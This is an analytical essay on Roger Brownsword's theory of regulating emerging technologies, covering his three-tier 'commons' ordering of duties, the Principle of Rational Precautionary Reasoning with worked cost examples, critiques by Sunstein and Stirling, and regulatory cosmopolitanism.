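# Roger Brownsword on precaution, stewardship and regulatory cosmopolitanism for emerging technologies

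## Stewardship and the three tiers of regulatory responsibility

Roger Brownsword is a British legal scholar who writes about how law should respond to new technologies. For more than twenty years he has worked with Deryck Beyleveld of Durham University on what Bournemouth University calls "a distinctive morally-driven approach to law" in its profile *Professor Roger Brownsword*. They first set out this approach in *Law as a Moral Judgment* (1986). According to the UK government's biography *Professor Roger Brownsword*, he sat from 2004 to 2010 on the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that reports on ethical questions in medicine and biology. In 2011 he became chair of the Ethics and Governance Council of UK Biobank, a research collection of volunteers' health data and biological samples. He uses "regulator" broadly to mean anyone, public or private, responsible for steering conduct,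 including a ministry that issues rules or a company that designs a product so that customers cannot misuse it.

Brownsword's work deals with two problems, and more evidence helps with only one. In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning* (2012), Beyleveld and Brownsword separate concerns about harm to health, safety or the environment from concerns about harm to moral interests. Nanoparticles in cosmetics raise the first kind of concern. Nobody may yet know whether they injure people, but research could settle the question. Experiments on human embryos raise the second kind, because two people can agree on every fact about such an experiment and still disagree about whether it wrongs anyone. In an earlier chapter, *Rights, responsibility and stewardship* (2009), Brownsword described regulators in this position as facing demands that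 are often irreconcilable, because some citizens put individual autonomy first and others the public good.

### Prudence, precaution and stewardship

The ordinary tool for uncertain harm is risk assessment. Beyleveld and Brownsword call an undesirable possible consequence a hazard, and its disvalue the hazard's severity. Then

risk = probability of the hazard × severity of the hazard.

A one-in-a-hundred chance of damage worth £1 million is a risk of £10,000. A regulator can compare that sum with the expected benefit of the activity, which is the value of the hoped-for outcome multiplied by its probability. The regulator cannot use this method without a probability, or at least a range of probabilities.

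The precautionary principle applies when scientists have not settled the facts. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. Under Principle 15, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This wording is fairly modest, since it removes one excuse for delay and still requires measures to be cost-effective. Critics such as Gary Marchant and Douglas Sylvester object when regulators use the principle to avoid hard choices by acting against a feared harm without counting what society gives up. Beyleveld and Brownsword accept the objection and propose a separate rule for feared harms whose probability nobody can estimate.

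Brownsword set precaution beside two other duties in a 2011 article for the *Northern Ireland Legal Quarterly*, *Responsible Regulation: Prudence, Precaution and Stewardship*. His other writing from about that time shows what he means by the three terms. In *Regulatory prudence I* (2012), a chapter of their textbook, he and Morag Goodwin describe the challenge of prudence as reducing risk to an acceptable level. They write that prudential concerns are uncontroversial because they are self-interested, and everyone with an instinct for survival shares them. Individuals can avoid some risks themselves, for example by hanging washing outside if they distrust tumble-dryers. But nobody can live a normal life at a safe distance from road traffic and factory machinery, so regulators have to manage those risks.

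Precaution concerns the same harms when experts disagree about whether they will occur or how likely they are, so it differs from prudence in how much the regulator knows. Stewardship differs from both in what the regulator protects. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) cites the 2011 article when he names the preconditions of any human community "the commons". Beyleveld and Brownsword cite the same article when they mention technologies that "might destroy the essential infrastructure for human existence".

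The term "stewardship" was already used in public health. Hervey (2011), in *The European Union, Its Court of Justice, and "Super-Stewardship" in Public Health*, traces it to the World Health Organization's report for 2000, which gave governments "ultimate responsibility" for health within the state, and to the Nuffield Council's 2007 report on public health. In the Nuffield version, a liberal state must look after the important needs of its people, individually and collectively, and provide conditions that allow them to be healthy, with particular attention to health inequalities. The Council included an eight-rung "intervention ladder", on which each higher rung needs a stronger justification. On the lowest rung, the state does nothing or simply monitors. On the rungs above, it informs people, enables choices, changes defaults, offers incentives, imposes disincentives, restricts choice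 and, at the top, eliminates it.

The ladder ranks the means a state might use by how intrusive they are, but it doesn't rank the ends, which were quite mixed. The Council's aims, as reproduced in Hampshire County Council's *Archived decisions*, include clean air and water, safe food and appropriate housing, but also programmes that help people overcome addictions and other unhealthy behaviours. In *Public health interventions* (2013), Brownsword defined the object of stewardship more precisely as the essential infrastructural conditions for human well-being, which regulators must protect because they are "the staging for all human activity".

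### The commons and the ordering of duties

By 2019 Brownsword had developed this into a general theory of regulators' responsibilities. He objects that lawyers and policymakers treat every guiding principle as open to reasonable dispute, which leaves their decisions without a foundation. He also objects that they constantly balance rights, interests and policies against one another without ranking them. As a remedy, he adapts the medical principle "first, do no harm", so that regulators must first ensure that no harm comes to the conditions on which everybody's life and prospects depend.

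One of the three parts of the commons is the conditions for human existence, which include oxygen, food, water, shelter, protection against contagious disease and assault, and whatever treatment is available for the sick. Brownsword and Somsen, in *Law, Innovation and Technology* (2021), set out the view that Covid-19 was an example of an acute threat to the global commons.

The next conditions are those for agency and self-development. To do more than defend themselves, people need enough trust in others and enough predictability to plan. They must be able to choose their own ends, reason about means, make and follow rules, and form a sense of who they are. Brownsword illustrates the difference with novels. Human existence is at stake in Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*, whereas the citizens of Orwell's *1984* and Huxley's *Brave New World* survive but have lost their agency.

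The last part of the commons is the conditions for moral agency, meaning the capacity to form a view of the right thing to do, with regard to others as well as oneself, and to act on it. Brownsword takes an example from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagines an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens hardly notice them and almost never behave badly. When asked why their conduct is good, these Athenians have no answer. Brownsword concludes that they are not moral beings, because their good conduct depends too much on the laws. He means this part of the commons to be impartial between moral outlooks, though whether it is impartial is open to dispute.

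Brownsword argues that protecting the commons should come first. Humans have biological needs that most planets would not meet. They are also agents, with projects that often clash. Both the projects and the clashes require a setting in which people can act at all. Whatever an agent wants, selfish or moral, depends on that setting, so every agent who thinks about it has reason to give its protection the highest priority.

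The fundamental values that define a particular community rank below the commons. Brownsword's chapter *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies: First Do No Harm (to the Commons)* (2021) uses the National Health Service as its British example. He thinks that solidarity arguably underpins the service, and he predicts uproar if a government put patients' data into a transatlantic trade deal. Communities may adopt different values at this level, provided those values are consistent with the commons. Many states profess respect for human dignity, for example, but some understand it as empowering individuals and others as limiting what anyone may do with human life, such as buying and selling it.

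The bottom tier is the search for an acceptable balance of legitimate interests. The liability of internet companies for what their users post is a typical case. Strict liability might stop useful services from growing, while complete immunity would attract copyright infringers and terrorists. Most legal systems compromise by giving companies immunity until they know about the illegal content.

Brownsword ranks these duties lexically, so responsibilities in a higher tier "always outrank those in a lower tier". A regulator considering a new technology asks first whether it threatens the commons, then whether it crosses one of the community's red lines, and only then how to balance the remaining interests. Brownsword adapts Ronald Dworkin's description of rights as "trumps", treating constitutive values such as human rights as trumps against ordinary interests and the commons as "a super-trump".

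How a regulator should treat an interest then depends heavily on which tier it is assigned to, and privacy could fit any of the three. If people cannot develop a self without some space free from observation, privacy belongs to the commons, and Brownsword holds that people may not bargain it away, even collectively, except to protect a more important part of the commons. Privacy might instead be a value by which one community defines itself, or one informational interest among many, which regulators may trade off against medical research on terms that change with social habits. Regulators can use the tiers to work out what follows from each classification, but the tiers are much less useful for choosing one.

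### Two reports from the Nuffield Council

Brownsword's best illustration of what is wrong with balancing is a 2017 report on non-invasive prenatal testing by the Council on which he had once served. In this kind of testing, a laboratory examines fetal DNA from a sample of the pregnant woman's blood. The Council weighed the interest of women and their partners in making informed reproductive choices against equality, fairness and inclusion, which matter particularly to disabled people and to future children. It recommended a relatively restrictive approach.

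Brownsword finds no fault with the procedure. The Council consulted widely, argued in good faith and used evidence where it could, and its recommendation would surely survive judicial review. But he objects that a much more permissive recommendation, giving more weight to reproductive autonomy and to a woman's "right to know", would have survived too and could have earned the same praise. Nobody can say who bore the burden of justification, how heavy it was, or why the restrictive answer is more acceptable than the permissive one.

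The Council's 2018 report on genome editing and human reproduction followed a similar method and again reached a fairly conservative position. Brownsword noticed, though, that for a few paragraphs the Council considered the interests of humanity as a whole. Editing the human genome might inadvertently lead to the extinction of the species, or it might rescue humans who had catastrophically damaged the conditions for their own existence. He sees in these passages a glimpse of a duty that should not be weighed against other interests.

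How much the three tiers would have helped the Council with prenatal testing depends on the community. If the British public regards equality and the inclusion of disabled people as part of what makes it the community it is, then restriction follows from a value that outranks ordinary interests, and the Council could have given that as its reason. If the public holds no such commitment, or holds an equally deep one to reproductive choice, the Council still has two defensible answers. Brownsword limits the questions on which regulators may rely on balancing alone, but he does not claim to have improved balancing itself.

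Genome editing is a harder case for Brownsword. The risk of human extinction counts against it and the prospect of rescuing humanity counts for it, and both belong in the top tier because they concern the conditions for human existence. A regulator can tell from the ordering that the stakes are of the highest kind, but not whether to permit the research.

### How far the priority can go

Under a lexical ordering, no benefit at a lower tier can offset a threat to a higher one. Suppose that a new industrial process would make most people richer and more comfortable, but carries a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining some condition that human life depends on. A conventional risk assessor would multiply the severity of that ruin by its probability and compare the result with the benefits. The assessor might still forbid the process, because the loss would be enormous, but would allow it if the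 probability were low enough. If any chance of damage counts as a threat to the commons, a lexical regulator must forbid the process even at one in a trillion. Since hardly any activity has exactly zero chance of causing such damage, this regulator would rarely get as far as considering the community's values, let alone balancing interests.

Brownsword sometimes writes as if he accepted this. Where a technology poses an existential threat, he says in the 2021 chapter, "a regulatory policy of precaution and zero risk is indicated". Society may have to restrict technologies it values, but this is better than discovering that they have destroyed the conditions for enjoying them. He requires that the concern be "well-founded", but does not say how much evidence makes it so. His position with Beyleveld is milder, since there a catastrophic outcome may justify a rebuttable presumption in favour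 of precaution.

The two positions are compatible if regulators consider probability first. On this reading, they decide whether a threat is likely enough to count, and absolute priority applies only to those that are. This seems the most defensible version of the scheme, but it needs a threshold, and Brownsword gives none. If regulators raise the threshold whenever the benefits at stake are large, they are again weighing risks against benefits, just at an earlier stage. They could set it without considering benefits, for instance by ignoring any danger much smaller than the natural hazards people already live with, but someone would still have to justify the figure.

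His argument for priority also supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Every project depends on breathable air, so no project could be worth the loss of all of it. This does not show that no project is worth making the air very slightly worse, a choice environmental regulators face routinely. The argument establishes that the commons must not fall below the level at which people can live and act, but it gives no reason to refuse trade-offs above that level. Brownsword's phrase "essential conditions" suggests such a minimum. If he means one, absolute priority looks much more reasonable, though regulators would have to find out where the minimum is.

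Under this ordering, a small threat to the top tier overrides only benefits from the lower tiers. Brownsword counts available medical treatment among the conditions for existence, so the benefits of a new drug or diagnostic test could also belong to the top tier. This weakens the objection about tiny risks, at least for medicine. It also means that many of the hardest cases will involve conflicts between parts of the commons.

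Brownsword admits that the ordering does not settle these "horizontal" conflicts, and that there is "more to be said" about them. For example, a government facing an epidemic might want every resident to carry a device that records whom they meet. The device would help protect people against contagious disease, but it would also remove much of the private space that, on one of his readings, people need to become themselves. Protecting life would then conflict with protecting agency, and both have the highest rank.

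One possible rule is that existence always takes priority over agency, because the dead have no agency to protect. Brownsword hints at some ranking among the conditions when he allows people to compromise one for the sake of "some more important condition of the commons". Yet a strict rule of existence first would approve almost any surveillance that saved lives, and it would give little basis for objecting to the society in *Brave New World*, where the population is healthy and safe. His reading of that novel commits him to resisting the rule. In a footnote to the 2019 article, he says that deciding whether a matter concerns existence or agency is not a high priority, so long as it is a bottom-line condition. That is true when protecting both requires the same action, but when they conflict, a regulator who ranks one above the other has to know which one the matter concerns.

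An earlier version of the theory made such conflicts easier to see. In *Regulating biobanks* (2013), Brownsword's separate bottom lines included stewardship of the "agency commons" and a duty not to rely so heavily on technical fixes that the conditions for moral community suffer. He warned that a biobank built for public health might look like an unimpeachable act of stewardship and still help corrode moral community. By 2019 he had brought both concerns inside the commons, which made the theory tidier but placed the tension within a single duty.

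In the top tier, a regulator may have to weigh life against privacy with no better measure than the Nuffield Council had for prenatal testing. But the scheme lets the regulator weigh one part of the commons only against another part. A government could defend the tracking device by pointing to lives saved, but not by pointing to revenue from selling the data.

### Whether stewardship adds anything

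Governments had duties to protect their populations long before anybody called them stewards. Critics of the Nuffield Council's 2007 report asked what the stewardship model added to John Stuart Mill's liberalism, and they found the discussion of the concept short on detail. Brownsword, Baldwin and Schmidt (2009), in *Stewardship, Paternalism and public health*, replied in defence of the framework. John Coggon raised the matter again in the symposium that included Brownsword's 2011 article, in a paper with the title *What help is a steward?*

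The doubt has some force because the word is so loose. *Charting Regulatory Stewardship in Health Research* describes stewardship as "a heterogeneous concept" and gives the example of a New Zealand statute that defines it as "active planning and management of medium- and long-term interests", which any competent civil service does. A steward on the Nuffield definition is also hard to distinguish from a decent government with a health ministry.

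Brownsword's later version of stewardship goes beyond ordinary public duty in two respects. The first is that it binds every regulator, international or national, public or private. This goes further than Hervey, who considered the objection that stewardship belongs to states, because the procedures that make public action legitimate assume a single political community, and answered that a modified "super-stewardship" could still apply to the European Union. Brownsword's version also covers companies whose designs shape how millions of people behave. This makes the worry about legitimacy more serious, because no electorate can correct a company that decides what the commons requires.

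The second is that the people who benefit cannot release the regulator from the duty. Voters can ordinarily tell a government to protect them less, for example by choosing lower taxes over better flood defences. But Brownsword holds that it is "neither rational nor reasonable" for people to authorise damage to the commons, individually or together, unless they do so to protect a more important part of it. This is a large claim because it puts some decisions beyond the reach of a democratic majority. It rests entirely on his argument that every human purpose depends on the commons, and calling the regulator a "steward" does not strengthen it.

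## When it is rational to act on an unproven fear

A regulator who accepts a duty to protect the commons must still decide what to do when nobody can show whether a new technology threatens it. The precautionary principle is the best-known guide for such cases. Beyleveld and Brownsword think its critics are mostly right, and they propose a narrower rule that they believe avoids the criticism.

### The case against the precautionary principle

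The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) does not object to weak versions, which allow but do not require regulators to act before they have proof of harm. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, classifies the Rio wording as weak. He objects to the strong version, which requires regulators to act against any scientifically plausible risk, no matter how speculative the evidence or how high the cost.

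A common complaint about the strong version is that it wastes money. Unless the harm would be catastrophic, it makes no sense to spend a fortune preventing something with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Sunstein agrees, but he thinks the more basic problem is that a society that impoverished itself this way would also be running a serious risk, which the principle ought to forbid too.

The same difficulty arises with particular technologies. Long trials keep unsafe drugs off the market, but some patients die waiting for drugs that work. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Because both choices carry dangers, a regulator who applied the strong version of the precautionary principle consistently would have to forbid both regulation and inaction. Sunstein concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all". He thinks people miss this because they notice only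 some of the dangers. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they dwell on how terrible an outcome would be without asking how likely it is.

Beyleveld and Brownsword accept most of this, and they also accept Marchant and Sylvester's objection. In *Complex Technology, Complex Calculations* (2009), they had already concluded that the principle "has no future" in its present form.

In their 2012 paper, Beyleveld and Brownsword add that uncertainty alone does not strengthen the case for restricting a technology. Suppose experts agree that mobile phones cause headaches, and regulators decide that phones are useful enough to justify the headaches. If some experts then begin to doubt the link, the case for restricting phones is no stronger than before. It would become stronger only if experts began to suspect something worse than headaches. But they also reject the view that regulators should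 always wait for full scientific certainty.

### The Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning

Their own rule, the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning (PRPR), is meant for what they call extreme uncertainty. In this situation, regulators fear that an activity might cause a specific harm, and they know what they would give up by restricting the activity. But they cannot carry out a risk assessment, because they can say only that the probability of harm lies somewhere between 0 and 1.

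They can either restrict the activity or permit it, and each choice could turn out to be a mistake:

| | The activity would cause the harm | The activity would not cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict it** | Regulators prevent the harm | Error: society loses the benefit for nothing |
| **Permit it** | Error: the harm occurs | Society keeps the benefit |

Under the PRPR, regulators compare the two errors and choose the option that "avoids the least acceptable outcome". Beyleveld and Brownsword illustrate this with the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull, which disrupted air travel in spring 2010. Regulators had some evidence about volcanic ash, but suppose they had known only that it might bring down aircraft. Grounding flights unnecessarily would disrupt and inconvenience passengers, but wrongly allowing them would cause deaths, which is worse, so regulators should ground the flights.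 Their decision would still have been rational if the ash later proved harmless.

The same reasoning can favour permission. Imagine that regulators fear a vaccine might cause mild headaches, don't know how likely this is, and know that the vaccine prevents a fatal disease. Withholding it would be the worse mistake, so they should allow it. Beyleveld and Brownsword call this decision precautionary too, because the regulators are guarding against the needless loss of a benefit. This largely answers Sunstein's charge that precaution leads to paralysis, since regulators who follow the PRPR consider the dangers of both acting and doing nothing.

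The rule has two limits. Once experts can estimate the probability, regulators must return to ordinary risk assessment. And if research could settle the doubt, the PRPR supports at most a moratorium, because regulators have no grounds for permanently banning something they may soon understand. Beyleveld and Brownsword contrast this kind of doubt with doubts that no evidence could remove, such as whether another being has a mind.

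A moratorium makes sense only if somebody uses the time to find out more. In their 2009 chapter, Beyleveld and Brownsword criticise blanket bans on physician-assisted suicide for this reason. Supporters of a ban fear that legalisation would put pressure on vulnerable people, but while the ban lasts nobody in that country can discover whether the fear is justified.

They were more sympathetic to the European Union's long halt on approving genetically modified crops, which they thought did not look disproportionate. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow provisional measures when evidence is insufficient, if the state seeks better information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. But the WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed its approval procedures. A moratorium can easily become a ban if regulators fail to end it.

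### A worked example

Beyleveld and Brownsword also consider a case between extreme uncertainty and ordinary risk. A project may bring a benefit worth €10,000, with a probability of 30–70%. It may also cause a harm costing €20,000, with a probability of 5–20%. Experts cannot say which figures within these ranges are more likely. The expected values are therefore:

- expected benefit: 30–70% of €10,000, or €3,000–7,000
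- expected cost: 5–20% of €20,000, or €1,000–4,000

An optimist would take the highest benefit and the lowest cost, expect a net gain of €6,000, and proceed. A pessimist would take the lowest benefit and the highest cost, expect a net loss of €1,000, and refuse. Beyleveld and Brownsword ask whose mistake would be worse. They reason that a mistaken optimist stands to lose €4,000, while a mistaken pessimist gives up a gain of €7,000. The pessimist's mistake is worse, so the regulator should proceed.

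Minimax regret is a standard method in decision theory for problems of this kind. For each option, the regulator works out the most it could fall short of the best available choice, then picks the option with the smaller shortfall. If the regulator proceeds and the pessimist was right, the regret is the €1,000 that refusal would have saved. If the regulator refuses and the optimist was right, the regret is the missed net gain of €6,000. A regulator using minimax regret would therefore also proceed.

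The two methods can disagree because Beyleveld and Brownsword compare only the top of each range. Suppose the benefit had a probability of 10–50% and the harm one of 20–22%. The expected benefit would be €1,000–5,000 and the expected cost €4,000–4,400. On their method the regulator should proceed, because €5,000 is more than €4,400. But the project could gain at most €1,000 net and could lose as much as €3,400, so refusing has the smaller maximum regret. Minimax regret seems the better method here. A regulator who proceeds and suffers the harm may still receive some of the benefit, and one who refuses also avoids some of the cost, so the regulator should compare net results.

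In the original example, a regulator with no probabilities would compare a €20,000 harm with a €10,000 benefit, and the PRPR would favour refusal. Even rough probability ranges from experts are enough to make it favour going ahead instead.

The example shows how the PRPR differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In terms of expected value, the worst result of proceeding is a loss of €1,000 and the worst result of refusing is zero, so a regulator using maximin would refuse. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) considers the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though it may make sense when nobody can assign probabilities. The PRPR and maximin usually lead to the same choice then, because the worst outcome of each option is the error in the table above. Sunstein is therefore closer to Beyleveld and Brownsword than their disagreement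 about precaution suggests.

### The collider and nanofoods

The Large Hadron Collider is an underground machine near Geneva in which physicists smash protons together at close to the speed of light. Before it started running, some people feared it might destroy the world, perhaps by creating small black holes or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a tiny, dense sphere. Stopping the project needlessly would have deprived physics of a great deal of knowledge, but wrongly allowing it would have meant losing everything. Under extreme uncertainty, the PRPR would therefore have required regulators to prohibit it.

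Beyleveld and Brownsword reply that people who think this proves the rule absurd do not really believe the uncertainty was extreme. These people think physicists had good reason to consider a disaster very unlikely, and in that case the PRPR does not apply and regulators should use ordinary risk analysis. Anyone who had no idea whether the machine would destroy the Earth would be reasonable to leave it switched off.

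This is a good defence of the rule's logic, but it makes the result depend almost entirely on how the evidence is described. Beyleveld and Brownsword point out that having no good reason to expect a disaster is different from having good reason to think it very unlikely, but they set the distinction aside for the sake of argument. Yet a regulator in the first position might still be in extreme uncertainty, while one in the second could approve the machine.

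Nanofoods are a less dramatic case. In 2010 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee reported on foods and packaging that contain extremely small engineered particles. The particles might make low-fat food taste better or keep food fresh for longer. But some do not break down in the stomach, and scientists had done very little research on what happens to them in the gut. Findings about inhaled particles were of limited use because the gut is so different from the lungs.

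The committee called for more research and for changes to EU law so that safety rules would cover all nanomaterials in food, but it did not propose a ban. Beyleveld and Brownsword think these measures would be justified under the PRPR if the uncertainty were extreme, because wrongly assuming that the particles were safe would be worse than some unnecessary checking. If the uncertainty were less than extreme, any responsible regulator would still run the usual safety tests on a new food. The recommendations would be sensible either way, so the case is a weak test of the rule.

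### Stricter precaution for the commons

Brownsword argues for stronger precaution when the conditions of human life are at stake. Under the 2012 paper's presumption against catastrophic risks, those who oppose precaution must justify their position. The presumption can apply as soon as some experts fear a catastrophe, so it isn't limited to cases of extreme uncertainty. The zero-risk policy in the 2021 chapter *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies* is even stricter.

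Brownsword returned to the subject in *On Technological Innovation, Inequality, Regulations and Governance* (Peruzzo, Vilaça and colleagues, 2025), an interview for a Brazilian philosophy journal. He said that precaution, as the Rio Declaration expresses it, is "absolutely appropriate" for the top-tier conditions but "might not be appropriate everywhere". He described the complaint that protecting the environment is expensive or inconvenient as a "lower-level argument".

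Brownsword defends a stronger position than the Rio text, which asks only for cost-effective measures. He could accept that limit by using cost to choose between equally protective measures, while denying that cost can justify having no protection. But cost is not always a lower-tier matter. Sunstein notes that very expensive regulation can damage people's health, and Brownsword counts health care among the conditions for human existence.

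Whether this stricter line fits the even-handed PRPR depends on the probabilities. The two fit well under extreme uncertainty, because the PRPR requires regulators to decide which error is worse and the three tiers can supply a standard for deciding. If damage to the commons is always worse than losing an ordinary benefit, a regulator who compares the errors fairly will choose precaution every time.

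The PRPR and the 2021 policy differ when experts can estimate the danger, because regulators who follow the PRPR then return to ordinary risk assessment. In the collider case, Beyleveld and Brownsword were willing to treat even the destruction of the world under ordinary analysis, rather than the PRPR, if evidence showed that its probability was very low. To reach the same result under the 2021 policy, Brownsword would have to say that the fear was not "well-founded", a test for which he gives no threshold.

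The 2012 paper discusses a similar question about criminal trials. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. If the two errors were equally bad, proof that guilt was more likely than innocence would be enough. If convicting the innocent were absolutely forbidden, courts would need proof beyond any possible doubt, which Beyleveld and Brownsword compare to a demand for "zero risk". Courts would then acquit almost everybody. They accept some risk of convicting the innocent because acquitting the guilty is also a serious mistake. Regulators could set a threshold for threats to the commons in the same way, but that would again mean weighing danger against benefit.

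### Who decides that uncertainty is extreme

Both sides have a reason to dispute whether the uncertainty is extreme, because so much depends on the answer. Opponents of a technology may insist that nobody knows anything about the danger, while its developers may estimate a probability from very little evidence. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, warns that established industries are usually in the best position to get regulators to adopt their view of the evidence. His examples of self-serving interpretations of uncertainty include asbestos, tobacco and lead in petrol.

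The best reply is that regulators can use a range of probabilities when they don't know the exact one. In the worked example, Beyleveld and Brownsword's method favours proceeding as long as the harm's expected cost cannot exceed €7,000. For a harm of €20,000, this means a probability of no more than 35%. People could then argue about whether the probability might be higher than 35%, which is a much better question than whether their ignorance is "extreme".

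This helps less with catastrophes. If everything could be lost, even a tiny upper limit on the probability may still mean an enormous expected loss. Regulators would need experts to justify an extremely low figure, which they are often least able to do when a technology is entirely new.

### Two possible catastrophes

Comparing errors works best when one is clearly worse, but sometimes both could be catastrophic. A country might fear that nuclear power will lead to a terrible accident, and also that giving it up will contribute to disastrous climate change. If the two errors are equally bad, the PRPR gives no reason to choose one option over the other. The Nuffield Council's report on genome editing raised the same problem, since the technology might either endanger humanity or save it.

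Beyleveld and Brownsword met a version of this difficulty when they discussed Pascal's Wager in their 2009 chapter. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they lose little if they are wrong, whereas an unbeliever who is wrong loses everything. But there might be a different god who punishes people for believing in Pascal's. People can always match an imagined disaster on one side with one on the other, for example by claiming that closing the collider would prevent a discovery that would one day save the Earth.

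Regulators can exclude most of these invented catastrophes. The 2012 paper holds that a mere logical possibility is not enough when evidence could bear on the question, so regulators may ignore a catastrophe that has no empirical support. This rules out the fanciful rival to the collider disaster, but not nuclear accidents or climate change, which both have evidence behind them. When there are real dangers on both sides, regulators can compare their scale and reversibility, or look for a third option such as another source of energy. A moratorium would not be a neutral compromise, because delay may bring about one of the disasters.

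If no such difference or third option exists, the PRPR leaves the choice open. This is a limitation, though Beyleveld and Brownsword's critics have not solved the problem either. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) ends his discussion of unknown probabilities with what he calls a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

### Precaution as a wider inquiry

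Stirling thinks precaution is more valuable as a way of investigating and debating a technology than as a rule for deciding about it. He distinguishes several kinds of incomplete knowledge. Regulators may know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, which is the situation the PRPR was designed for. They may face ambiguity, when people disagree about how to describe or value the outcomes, or ignorance, when nobody has thought of the outcome that matters. Damage to the ozone layer was a surprise of this last kind, so regulators could not have compared the two errors beforehand.

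Ambiguity also causes trouble for the PRPR, because regulators have to decide which error is less acceptable and people may reasonably disagree. For prudential questions, Beyleveld and Brownsword tell regulators to use the interests and preferences of the people they act for. This works well enough for volcanic ash, because nearly everyone would rather miss a flight than die in a crash. It is much harder for genetically modified crops, where farmers, consumers and environmentalists may each fear a different error.

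Stirling wants regulators to examine more options and consult more people before they decide. They should look at a product's whole life cycle, compare it with possible substitutes, question its claimed benefits, and use knowledge from outside the usual specialisms, such as what birdwatchers knew about fish stocks. Regulators can also choose measures between prohibition and permission, including licensing, labelling, containment and continued monitoring. Restricting one technology may help another, as limits on nuclear power can benefit renewable energy. This takes time and money, so he proposes an initial screening to reserve the fullest inquiry for the cases that need it.

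Beyleveld and Brownsword can reply that an inquiry has to end at some point. Even after consulting experts and citizens widely, regulators may not know how likely a harm is, and they must still permit the technology or restrict it. Stirling accepts that precaution needs more detailed methods to put it into practice, and the PRPR could be one of them. Regulators could use his kind of inquiry to find the options and the possible harms, and then use the PRPR to compare errors if they still had no probabilities.

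Even then, the PRPR would not cover dangers nobody had foreseen. Stirling suggests that regulators hedge against these by favouring flexible and reversible technologies. This seems sensible even when nobody can name a specific harm, because people can stop using a reversible technology if something goes wrong. Regulators cannot justify that preference with the PRPR in its present form, since they need a feared harm before they can compare the errors.

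## What must be common to all communities and what may differ

Countries, like farmers and environmentalists, can disagree about which error would be worse, and Brownsword does not think every such disagreement needs a single answer. In his view, which he calls regulatory cosmopolitanism, every regulator must protect the commons, but the duties in the two lower tiers may vary between communities.

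He explained this to Peruzzo and colleagues with a thought experiment in which humans arrive on Earth for the first time, with the technology of 2024. They have different plans and values, and they expect to split into separate communities, some keen on technology and others wary of it. Before they separate, they agree, above all, to protect the conditions that allow them to live here and to form communities at all.

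Real humans never made such an agreement, but Brownsword thinks the commitment binds them anyway. He calls it "prior to" anything that states agree among themselves. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, but every state already depends on a habitable planet and some degree of peace. In *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology*, Brownsword (2025) similarly argues that a constitutional right binds a community because that community recognises it, whereas the "foundational conditions", his newer name for the commons, bind whether or not anyone recognises them. In practice, though, people will protect these conditions only if they recognise them.

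The settlers' agreement therefore illustrates the duty but doesn't create it, because a promise that people would have made, but didn't, cannot bind them. Real humans share the settlers' reason for agreeing, which is that each of them needs the planet for whatever they want to do.

This leaves much to local choice. Suppose scientists could alter the genome so that people lived to 150. Brownsword would let each community decide whether to allow it, and he expects people who disliked a ban to travel abroad for treatment if they could afford to. He sees a case for international involvement only if the choice affected other communities, for example if a country could not cope with its elderly population and turned to its neighbours for support.

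### Three rival ethics

In *Human Dignity, Ethical Pluralism, and the Regulation of Modern Biotechnologies*, Brownsword (2009) identifies three ethical positions that make it hard to agree on limits to biotechnology. Utilitarians judge a practice by its overall benefits and harms. Defenders of human rights ask whether it respects individuals' rights, which often depends on whether they consented. "Dignitarians", who include many Catholics, believe that people have a duty not to compromise human dignity, and that neither good consequences nor consent can excuse a breach. The three groups sometimes agree, as when they opposed human reproductive cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep.

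More often they disagree. Brownsword gave Peruzzo and colleagues the example of an employer who will hire only people willing to have a chip implanted. The chip tracks them but also enhances them in some way. A utilitarian might decide that the benefits outweigh the objections of the unwilling. A defender of rights would want to protect people who feel they must accept the chip to get a job. A dignitarian might think that nobody should do this to workers, even willing ones.

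Appealing to human dignity does not resolve such disputes, because people invoke it both to defend individual choice and to limit it. The restrictive reading also appears in human rights law. In *SH v Austria* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austrian restrictions on the use of donated eggs and sperm in fertility treatment. The decision worries Brownsword because the court seemed to let Austria rely on conservative dignitarian values.

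### Local ethics in a common market

Differences between communities become harder to tolerate when they trade with one another, because one country's moral objection can keep out another's goods. In *Genetic engineering, free trade and human rights*, Brownsword argues that free trade is a default policy rather than an end in itself. It is justified by the belief that it will do most for human welfare, so governments should look for an alternative if it does not. Even when it succeeds, it must be compatible with human rights and human dignity.

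This gives a community grounds for refusing a product, but it raises the question of whose idea of dignity counts. In the *Omega Spielhallen* case (2004), the authorities in Bonn banned a laser game in which players pretended to kill one another. The operator used British equipment and argued that the ban restricted trade within the European Union. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban, allowing Germany to protect dignity as understood in its constitution, even if other countries did not share that understanding.

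Brownsword's *Regulatory Coherence* (2014) notes two ways to account for this decision. A dignitarian can say that killing is not a fit subject for a game, even among consenting adults. A defender of rights could support the same ban if such games made players more willing to hurt people. Because the dignitarian argument does not depend on evidence that other countries can check, as the rights argument does, a government can more easily use it as a cover for protecting local businesses. A useful check is whether the government applies the same rule to its own producers, as Bonn did.

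### Coherence and the Brüstle case

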